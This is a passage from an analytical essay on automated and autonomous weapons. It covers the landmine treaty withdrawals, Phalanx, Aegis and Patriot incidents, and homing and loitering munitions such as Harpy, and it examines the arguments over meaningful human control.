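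These numbers are a poor measure of whether the ban works. They include people hurt by anti-vehicle mines and by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. Casualties rose in Syria largely because, after the Assad government fell, people returned home to areas where old explosives remained. The figures do show that a ban cannot do much for people whose governments stay outside it, or for those who live near armed groups that make their own mines. In 2024 these improvised mines caused more casualties than any other type of explosive in the ICBL's count.

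### Five withdrawals

The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania from the treaty took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Three countries have recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

All five countries lie next to or near Russia, which has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since 2022. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in a more versatile way. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes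 Finland's change of mind mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine, but also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States.

Critics of the withdrawals can cite the withdrawing countries' own militaries. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces argued that far more efficient weapons were available, that mines do not work well against mechanized infantry, and that watching minefields around the clock would tie up many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability.

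The Estonian assessment came nearly three years into Russia's full-scale invasion and only three months before the ministers' statement. Armies may change their minds as they learn from a war, but the evidence about mines seems unlikely to have changed much in those three months. Alliance politics probably mattered at least as much as lessons from the war.

The other main reply concerns the aftermath of using mines. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the *Landmine Monitor*, warns in Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* that if the withdrawing states use mines, clearing the land and helping the victims can take decades and enormous resources. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, raises the same worry about civilians and adds that such purchases erode the protections that other countries still observe. The withdrawing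 states could answer that an occupation would be worse for their civilians than a minefield. Neither argument depends on whether a human decides on each explosion.

The withdrawals may cause difficulties even for allies that stay in the treaty, because members may not help anyone use anti-personnel mines. Sweden interprets its obligations strictly, and the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) expects problems when Swedish forces operate with Finland's.

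### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine is still a member, but in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation until its war with Russia ends. It could not withdraw during the war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state engaged in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Finland and Poland could leave because they were at peace.

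Ukraine bases its legal case on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argues that it joined the mine ban relying on assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion removed that basis for joining.

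The ICBL answers that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict, and cites Article 73. This reads a lot into the article, which leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The Ottawa Treaty itself provides a much stronger objection. Its members accepted obligations that hold "under any circumstances", gave up the right to make reservations and agreed that nobody could withdraw in the middle of a war. These clauses were meant for events like an invasion. Human Rights Watch (2025) also calls the suspension unlawful and reports that several states have filed objections with the UN.

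The legal argument against Ukraine is convincing, but the result is uncomfortable because the treaty binds a country under attack while the invader, which never joined, uses mines freely. Ukraine's foreign ministry calls this an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor. In practice, Ukraine had moved away from the ban before July 2025. It missed its 2010 deadline to destroy its stockpile, was due to receive American anti-personnel mines under transfers announced in late 2024, and the ICBL has found growing signs that its forces use such mines.

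### American policy

The United States has changed its landmine policy with each recent administration. In 2014 the Obama administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. Landmine Monitor's *United States* records that the first Trump administration allowed "non-persistent" mines anywhere in the world. In June 2022 the Biden administration restored the Korean limit and, according to Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*, also ruled out producing or transferring the mines. Two years later it broke that rule by transferring mines to Ukraine.

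The Department of War reversed the Biden policy in December 2025 with its interim rules on self-destructing mines. FCNL now lists the United States among the countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. The ICBL's 2025 list, compiled before the reversal, did not include the United States. American policy would allow a mine that a passer-by can set off as long as it expires on time. The Ottawa Treaty's negotiators refused to make that exception.

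## Phalanx and Aegis: automatic defence under human supervision

Most campaigners against autonomous weapons have not objected to ships' automatic guns. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote a 2020 paper from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such weapons. The paper concluded that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, seem to stay "within the bounds of meaningful human control". They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions, not people, and a human can override them. People also often argue that armed forces use these systems only for defence and that operators know what rules the systems follow.

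### How Phalanx shoots down a missile

Phalanx fires 20-millimetre rounds and has its own radars and computer. Many similar guns depend on separate systems for some of the work, but NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* explains that Phalanx does all of it on a single mounting. In automatic mode an engagement goes like this:

1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and detects a moving object.
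2. The computer works out the object's speed and course, and tests whether it is fast enough to be a threat and heading for the ship. A slow object, or one that will pass well clear, fails the test.
3. A second radar tracks the object closely while the computer calculates where to aim, so that the rounds and the missile reach the same point at the same moment.
4. Once the missile is in range, the gun fires. Early versions fire 50 rounds a second.
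5. The tracking radar follows the rounds as well as the missile. The computer measures how far they are missing by and corrects the aim.
6. When the radar data indicate that the threat has gone, the gun stops firing and the search resumes.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the crew can override the gun manually, but nobody has to do anything between the first step and the last. The target profile is based mostly on motion, which does not establish whether an object is a missile or an aircraft, or which side it belongs to. A newer version has control stations and an infrared sensor so that operators can identify a target visually before engaging it (*Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer, RTX), but these help only if the operators have time to look.

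### From the horizon to the hull

A typical modern anti-ship missile flies at 500 to 600 miles per hour, 10 to 15 feet above the waves, according to Military Machine, a website about weapons. At that height the curve of the earth hides it from the ship for most of its flight. The horizon is about 4.1 × √*h* kilometres from a radar *h* metres above the water, so a radar 15 metres up has a horizon 16 kilometres away. A missile flying at 4 metres comes into view 8 kilometres beyond that, so the radar can first detect it at about 24 kilometres. At 550 miles per hour, or 246 metres a second, the missile reaches the ship 98 seconds later.

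A person can approve a shot in a minute and a half, and warships carry longer-range missiles for such shots. Phalanx fires at whatever gets past them. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* says it fires at about one mile from the ship, a distance the missile covers in 6.5 seconds. The gun needs two or three of those seconds for firing, but an operator who took five seconds to notice an alarm, read the display and press a button would leave it only 1.5. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound would cover the mile in about 2.4 seconds and hit the ship before the operator pressed the button.

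The number of missiles matters as well as their speed. If eight come over the horizon together, 98 seconds gives the crew about 12 seconds for each, and they have to keep track of all eight. Approving each target therefore becomes impossible in the last mile or under a heavy attack, but not in general. The speed of missiles doesn't justify leaving a system on automatic when an attack is unlikely.

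### Rules that Aegis crews set in advance

Aegis links the radars, computers and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, and can engage targets much further away than Phalanx can. Its computers control the weapons automatically "if desired", according to the Los Angeles Times. Crews set this up beforehand by entering conditional rules, called doctrine statements, into the ship's computers. An invented example is a rule to engage any object that is within 20 miles, below 200 feet, faster than 500 miles per hour, closing on the ship and not answering identification signals. A crew could limit the rule to one direction to exclude an airline route.

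The crew also chooses what happens when an object meets the conditions. At the more cautious settings, the computer labels the object or prepares the shot, but a person must act before a missile is launched. At the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the computer launches a missile unless someone intervenes. Crews can switch individual statements on and off as the situation changes.

Engineers set most of Phalanx's target profile long before any particular attack. An Aegis crew can write part of the profile for the waters it is sailing through, so human judgement is exercised closer to the time of an attack. Like a Harpy's operator, though, the crew is still judging a class of objects.

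### Objects and the people inside them

A weapon targets objects if its target profile describes things such as missiles, radars or ships, and persons if the profile describes a human body or behaviour. An incoming missile is the easiest case for machine selection because it has no crew or civilian use, cannot surrender, and can be destroyed without wronging anyone.

Phalanx can also engage aircraft. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri, whose Phalanx shot down the aircraft. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes the target as a banner of radar-reflecting material, meant to help the gun lock on. A plane and the banner it tows move at the same speed in the same direction, so a test based on motion can hardly distinguish them.

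Both aviators ejected, and the Yuugiri rescued them. A Japanese official first suspected a mechanical fault, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). That October, the paper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the inquiry had instead blamed the gunnery officer and the captain.

Saying that a weapon only targets objects is therefore a much better defence of it when the objects are uncrewed. The defence still partly applies to crewed objects, since a fighter aircraft, like a submarine, is fairly easy to recognize as military. But the objection from human dignity applies just as much when the victims are inside an aircraft.

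The table lists this incident with four others that bear on the reasons for accepting automatic defences.

| Incident | System | Deaths | How the shot came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 3 July 1988 | Aegis | 290 | The captain ordered it, relying on false reports from the crew |
| USS Missouri, 25 February 1991 | Phalanx | 0 | Another ship's gun fired in automatic mode |
| US Navy A-6, 4 June 1996 | Phalanx | 0 | The gun hit the towing aircraft; an inquiry blamed two officers |
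| RAF Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot | 2 | The crew fired, relying on the system's classification |
| US Navy F-18, 2 April 2003 | Patriot | 1 | A launcher fired automatically after an officer readied it |

### Iran Air 655

In mid-ocean, a warship may have little near it except other warships, but ships also defend themselves in crowded places. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Air corridors covered more than half the Gulf, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

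The ship's sensors tracked the airliner accurately. But a crew member picked up a military identification signal, perhaps from another aircraft on the ground, and labelled the plane an Iranian F-14 fighter. Another then repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although that sailor's own display should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking. Captain Will Rogers had first heard of the plane about four minutes earlier, had been busy with the gunboats since, and had less than a minute to decide. He ordered two missiles launched, which killed everyone on the airliner.

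The Pentagon first said that the plane was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported the inquiry's findings that the plane was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Time reported that the blame fell on the men, not the machines. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types.

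Bode and Watts think this verdict leaves out too much. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, which may explain the false reports of descent. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Even Crowe, who defended the captain, recommended better displays. But design and time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same data over a link, and its captain held fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

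The Vincennes case counts against two of the reasons for accepting these systems. The area was full of civilians, and acting in self-defence did not help the crew identify the plane. The case is weaker evidence against automatic fire. Flight 655 was above 13,000 feet and climbing when Rogers gave the order. A doctrine statement written for sea-skimming missiles would therefore not have matched it, though one written for attacking aircraft might have.

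Crews with far more experience of Aegis have since made similar mistakes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the cruiser fired at two American fighters in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and hit one. People on the ship's network had been treating a friendly aircraft as an incoming cruise missile.

### When the operators know the rules

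The crew of the frigate USS Jarrett knew what Phalanx does in automatic mode and had switched it to that mode while sailing with the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, two or three miles away, without injuring anyone. The encyclopaedia article *USS Jarrett* places this during a real attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, but The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a later false alarm, when sailors mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a launch.

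On either account the gun did what its operators had set it to do. They could have described its rules quite well, but they could not have predicted from those rules that friendly chaff would drift into its view with a battleship behind it. Human judgement could have helped before the gun fired, when someone could have asked whether automatic mode was wise with the Missouri so close.

### Patriot and the power to stop

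Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There would have been no friendly aircraft to hit there, and a false alarm would have mattered less than a missed warhead.

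In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, Patriot classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer an identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to a British inquiry that Bode and Watts cite, the system's criteria were broader than necessary because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

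Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which detected a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

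An army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews in both cases did what the army had trained them to do. He had warned in an unpublished paper in 1992 that the army would run into trouble if it relied on automatic mode. The army nevertheless reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army conceded that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

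More training would help, but Hawley doubts it would be enough. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and someone who has done nothing but watch for weeks may not understand the situation well enough to overrule the machine when it goes wrong.

People can also die because supervisors fail to activate a weapon in time. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode, and a lookout's report of an incoming missile never reached the officer in charge of weapons, according to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute.

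### The argument that control has become nominal

Bode and Watts argue that the human role in air defence has shrunk so far that it is often only a formality. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated, and studied the human role in several disasters. They hold that to have meaningful control over an attack, a person must understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the system recommends. The power to abort is also necessary, but does not make up for the lack of the others.

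Five of the short-range systems in the catalogue reportedly take about six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it, and Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate in that time. They also say that each upgrade gives the computer a little more of the work, until operators have very little to do but must still step in at exactly the right moment. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley says that in practice having "a warm body" at the controls has been enough.

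Bode and Watts's most original claim is that a nominal human role has quietly become normal because states have run these systems for decades without much objection. If so, diplomats could agree on a treaty requiring human control and find that militaries already take the term to mean very little.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A system can react in six seconds in automatic mode, but its operator may have longer to act. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down the Tornado had ten times as long. The case studies are all failures, so they don't show how often supervisors prevent a bad shot. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue also relies partly on manufacturers' marketing.

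The disasters do not fit the argument well. Besides Iran Air 655 and the Patriot incidents, they include Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down in 2020, killing 176. Of the 767 deaths in all these incidents, only the F-18 pilot's clearly followed from an automatic launch. Nobody has established which mode the Buk was in. Bode and Watts themselves think the Iranian system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that it would not have met the criteria for automatic engagement.

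They could answer that a human who relies on a machine's labels and has only seconds to act isn't really making the decision. That fairly describes the crew that shot down the Tornado. But it doesn't show that less automation would have saved the airliners, since poorly informed people under pressure might do worse with less help.

### Judging by outcomes

A defender of these systems can accept that human supervision is often nominal but argue that this does not matter. They would judge a defence by how many people it saves and how many it wrongly kills, compared with the alternatives. They would not want a ship's gun to wait for an operator to deliberate if the result was another missile strike like the one on the USS Stark.

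Patriot's record in 2003 gives this reply some support. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no casualties or damage. According to slides from an MIT course (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004), failing to fire at a missile might result in thousands of deaths, while wrongly shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people.

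Patriot's error rate looks far worse per engagement than per friendly flight. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. When there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a system that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile will fire a sizeable share of its shots at friendly aircraft.

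The outcomes test doesn't clearly favour automatic mode, because crews had an option besides automatic fire and no defence. They could have used automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for everything else. Early studies that Hawley worked on had found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the army's first guidance to crews was not to use it. The MIT slides' estimate of fewer than ten deaths also assumes a military aircraft, while shooting down an airliner could kill 290 people.

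Yet dividing the work by type of target depends on classifying targets correctly, so it would not by itself have saved either aircraft. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile, and it fired at the F-18 while trying to intercept a missile that did not exist. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification equipment, better links between systems and more control for operators. It also expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave them less time to use that control.

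## Fire-and-forget missiles: a human decision made at launch

A submariner or pilot who fires a homing weapon has usually found the target first, whereas an air-defence crew switches its system on and waits for whatever arrives. After launch, the homing weapon corrects its own course to compensate for poor aim and the target's attempts to escape.

### How homing weapons find their targets

One of the earliest fire-and-forget weapons was the Zaunkönig ("Wren"), a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones that picked up the noise of a ship's propeller so that it could steer towards the ship (Scharre and Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2015). Firing one into empty sea would have wasted it, so submarine crews first found a ship and then fired at it.

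Later weapons homed in on other signals. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), the US Navy first used a radar-guided glide bomb against ships in 1945, and the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile entered combat in 1958. An anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, follows an enemy radar's transmissions back to the antenna. *The Killer Robots Are Here*, by the legal scholar Crootof (2015), describes how the British anti-tank missile Brimstone compares radar echoes from the ground ahead with a target signature in its memory, rejects those that don't match and keeps searching until one does.

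Other guided weapons are aimed at a fixed location. A GPS-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates, and many cruise missiles keep to their route by comparing the ground below with a stored map. If the target is a truck that has since driven off, these weapons hit the spot where it stood. A homing missile could follow the truck, but it might also follow a different one.

### Lock-on before and after launch

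The likelihood of that mistake depends largely on when the seeker, the missile's target-finding sensor, first detects the target. With lock-on before launch, a human has chosen a particular object, and the seeker is already tracking it when the pilot fires. The missile starts out with the right target, though decoys may still draw it away.

With lock-on after launch, the target is too far away for the seeker to detect when the missile is fired. The missile flies to a point near where the target should be, switches on its seeker and attacks something that fits its target profile. Scharre and Horowitz note that such a missile may carry no data about the particular aircraft the pilot wants to hit. Without that data, it cannot distinguish the intended aircraft from another that fits the profile.

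The pilot has to choose when and where to fire so that only the intended aircraft are in view when the seeker switches on. The pilot may never have seen those aircraft. In long-range air combat, pilots decide whether to fire based on radar data, altitude, speed, the reply to an identification signal and a general sense of the situation.

A strike can therefore go wrong because the pilot misidentified the target or because the seeker found something else. Both kinds of error occurred in 2003, when a Patriot interceptor, fired at a missile that did not exist, hit an American F-18.

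### Is "semi-autonomous" the right label?

The US Department of Defense counts lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous when crews rely on tactics of this kind. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the rule that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Some autonomous weapons, such as supervised defences for ships and bases, are also exempt.

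Crootof thinks the label blurs the distinction it is supposed to make. If a human "selects" a target by limiting what the missile can find, then much more independent weapons could pass the same test, because they will all have some limits. No commander will simply tell a machine to eliminate the enemy. Crootof quotes the arms control advocate Mark Gubrud, who sees a loophole in the directive because it sets no limit on how sophisticated a homing munition's sensors and software may be.

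Crootof's test is whether a human picks the specific target, which she illustrates with a robot vacuum cleaner. In one mode, the owner puts the vacuum down on a dirty patch and it cleans there in a spiral. In another, it works out the size of the room and cleans as much of it as it can. The owner chooses the target in the first mode but only the battlefield in the second. Crootof would call the vacuum autonomous even if its owner only ever used it on single patches, because she classifies machines by what they can do.

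Scharre and Horowitz have a good reply for most existing missiles. A typical homing missile can't search a wide area for targets. If a pilot fires it without a known target, its seeker will probably find nothing in its narrow field of view, and the missile will run out of fuel. The pilot therefore has to know the target before firing because of the missile's physical limits, as well as because of training.

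This is a stronger defense of the missiles than of the definition, because the label depends on how crews use a missile. A missile with more fuel and a wider seeker could keep its label as long as crews still used it only against targets they had already found. Outsiders can hardly check a squadron's tactics, though they can estimate a missile's range. Crootof could not establish whether Brimstone's operators programmed it to look for one particular target or for anything with certain characteristics, and would count it as autonomous in the second case.

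### A radar on the roof of a school

Even if the pilot selects the target, that choice may do little to protect people near it. In an interview for Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead, judges it a legitimate target and fires. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects the radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch. Horowitz added that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

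Horowitz used the example to show how much autonomy armed forces have accepted since the 1980s. The attack raises the same problem of proportionality as a Harpy strike on such a radar, even though a pilot chose this particular target. That choice doesn't protect the children in the school if the pilot didn't know about it.

But the decision to launch did create a chance to check what was at the site. A pilot or planner who knows where the radar is can look at a map or photograph before anyone fires. If they find a school underneath, they can hold fire or use a smaller weapon. If they could easily have checked and didn't, they are at fault, just as they would be if they had dropped an unguided bomb.

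The missile's flight is short, so that check has little time to go out of date. Scharre and Horowitz give HARM a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. An enemy crew could hardly move a radar onto a school in that time, though the seeker could still pick up a second radar nearby that nobody had checked. Cruise missiles can fly for several hours, so their users have to rely on the type of target and what usually surrounds it, which works better for a bridge than for a radar on a truck.

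### Harpy and the open search

Harpy attacks the same kind of target as HARM, but its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that operators can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

Israel developed Harpy after its success against air defences in Lebanon in 1982. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, describes how this type of weapon works. It flies to an area its operators programmed in advance, switches on its seeker and looks for radars. It may follow rules about which radars to attack first, and move on to a secondary target if it can't find a priority one. Harpy then dives into its target and explodes. A weapon that circles and searches like this is called a loitering munition.

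IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon both "fire and forget" and "fully autonomous". HARM is also fire and forget, so that phrase doesn't distinguish the two. They differ in how long they fly and how much ground they cover. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a loitering munition's seeker and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. The area a seeker searches is roughly the weapon's speed, times the time it spends searching, times the width of the strip it can sense:

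area = speed × time × width

We assume that both weapons can sense radars in a strip 10 kilometres wide and that the missile turns on its seeker for the last 30 seconds of its flight. The true width of the strip depends on the radar, the terrain and the weapon's height, but doubling it for both weapons would double every area in the table and leave the comparison unchanged. The speeds come from Scharre and Horowitz.

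| Weapon | Time searching | Distance covered | Area searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile, 1,200 km/h | 30 seconds | 10 km | 100 km² |
| Homing missile, seeker on throughout | 4.5 minutes | 90 km | 900 km² |
| Harpy, 185 km/h | 1 hour | 185 km | 1,850 km² |
| Harpy, 185 km/h | 2.7 hours | 500 km | 5,000 km² |
| Harpy, 185 km/h | 9 hours | 1,665 km | 16,650 km² |

The missile searches faster than Harpy, at 200 square kilometres a minute compared with 31. Harpy covers more ground only because it can search for longer. It could search an area larger than Greater London in an hour, and one larger than Northern Ireland in nine hours.

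Sources disagree about how long Harpy can fly. Scharre and Horowitz derive their figure of at least 2.7 hours from a range of 500 kilometres, while Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, list a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. The larger search areas are upper limits, because Harpy spends part of its flight getting to the search area, probably doesn't loiter at top speed and may circle over the same ground. A second pass over the same ground is still a new search, because a radar that was off the first time may be on the second.

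Suppose an average of one radar per 1,000 square kilometres fits the target profile and has not been examined by anyone on the attacking side. In its 30 seconds, the missile has about a one in ten chance of coming across such a radar. Harpy would come across about five in 2.7 hours, although it can attack only one. Attacking an unexamined radar with the missile would be an accident that good tactics should prevent, whereas such radars are Harpy's normal targets.

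This makes the school harder to avoid. Before launch, Harpy's operators would have to check every place in the search area where a radar might be, and over several hours a mobile radar could move to a place that had none when they checked.

### Bounded delegation

A person who launches a fire-and-forget missile delegates part of the attack to a machine. The delegation is bounded if the person has limited the type of target, the area and the time tightly enough to foresee what the weapon will attack. A homing missile fired at a known radar easily meets this condition. The 1907 rule that torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed can be seen as an early limit of this kind.

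The US Department of Defense requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off or get further input from an operator. SIPRI similarly suggests judging loitering munitions by how complex the area is, how long they loiter and what control a human has during that time.

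Harpy is limited to a narrow type of target. It searches for radio frequencies its operators have specified, so if only military radars use those frequencies, nearly everything it finds will be a military objective. The limits on area and time depend on the operators. They might send it over desert for 20 minutes or over a crowded coast for hours, and it would be called "autonomous" in both cases.

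Newer models could loosen the limit on target type. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller weapon with a camera as well as a radar seeker that can automatically find and attack targets "of all types". A military radar can be identified by its transmissions, but a truck looks much the same whoever is driving it. Some munitions may now use image classifiers trained to recognize particular vehicles. Watts and Bode cite a report that Mini Harpy attacks on its own only when it homes in on a radar signal, and that a human guides it when it uses the camera. If so, the weapon is more restricted than the brochure suggests.

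Armed forces seem to have drawn the line in a similar place before. In 2017 SIPRI found only four loitering weapons in service that could carry out every step from search to attack on their own. All were Israeli, and those that also allowed human control seemed to operate fully autonomously only against air defences. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in control when it attacked Armenian forces with one of these weapons, the Harop. The targets included a bus full of volunteers. A person needs to look at a target like a bus before deciding whether to attack it, although looking does not guarantee a good decision.

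The United States, Britain and Germany cancelled fully autonomous loitering weapons at the development stage. SIPRI attributes the cancellations to cost, technical problems and controversy over machine targeting, and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. The US Navy, however, had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s and retired it in the 1990s, according to Scharre and Horowitz.

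Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) explains why land is a harder setting for munitions that search for targets. It is uncertain when and where they will strike, and they operate among many civilians and many kinds of object. The report suggests that this is why many current loitering munitions reportedly need a human to approve each strike.

Tight limits on where and how long a weapon searches can sometimes give a commander more control than choosing the target would. A commander might know of three enemy radars in an empty desert, look at all three, and send Harpy there for 20 minutes without knowing which one it will hit. A pilot who fires at a distant dot on a screen has chosen a particular target but may not know that it is an airliner. Those who insist that a human must choose each target can correctly reply that foreseeing an attack is different from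 choosing it, but it is hard to see who is wronged by that difference when the targets are radars in an empty desert. If the targets were people, the objection from human dignity would apply.

### Does a mine fit?

A mine is confined to the smallest area of any weapon discussed here, since it attacks only what comes to it. Scharre and Horowitz give this as one reason discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave mines out. Mines are also simple and therefore predictable, and the people who lay them generally know where each one is, or at least which area they have mined.

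But they can predict only the mechanism. A soldier who buries a mine beside a road may know who uses the road that week, but not who will use it in ten years. If the mine stays active indefinitely, its location gradually stops being a useful guide to who the victim will be. Scharre and Horowitz concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that keeping control of a mine also takes accurate records and control of the ground it lies in, both of which a retreating army may lose.

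An old-fashioned anti-personnel mine is therefore not a bounded delegation. A mine that destroys itself after four hours comes closer, because the soldier who lays it may have a fair idea of who will pass in that time. But it still limits the type of target poorly, because its fuse can't tell soldiers from civilians. That might not matter much on a battlefield that civilians have left, but it would near a village.

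Some mines release torpedoes, as Captor did. Russia and China have one called the PMK-2, which a passing ship sets off. It can pursue a ship some distance away, rather than exploding where it lies, and nobody has chosen that ship. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. Its torpedo may work much like the Wren, but the Wren's crew had found a ship before they fired.

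## The argument from precedent: whether machine selection alone makes a moral difference

Nobody picks out the ship that a mine sinks, the missile that Phalanx shoots down in automatic mode or the radar that Harpy dives into. People who see nothing morally new in AI weapons often appeal to such cases. Their reasoning, the argument from precedent, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some earlier weapons selected their targets without a human decision.
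2. People rightly judged those devices as weapons.
3. AI systems do not differ from them in any way that matters morally.
4. So AI systems are weapons, and people should judge them as weapons.

Under this conclusion, the users of an AI system are still to blame, but that does not mean they are permitted to use it, since some weapons are forbidden. To show that armies may use AI weapons, the second premise would have to be that people were right to accept the earlier automated weapons. That is plausible for Phalanx, but most governments reject it for anti-personnel mines.

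### Continuity and existing law

Horowitz comes close to this argument when he stresses how long armed forces have relied on missiles that nobody controls after launch. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), both then in the law department of the US Naval War College, make a legal case for continuity. They accept that the existing laws of war would forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons outright and only certain uses of others, as they do with rifles. They conclude that a general ban makes no sense as law or as policy, and that it could deprive armies of weapons that would harm fewer civilians.

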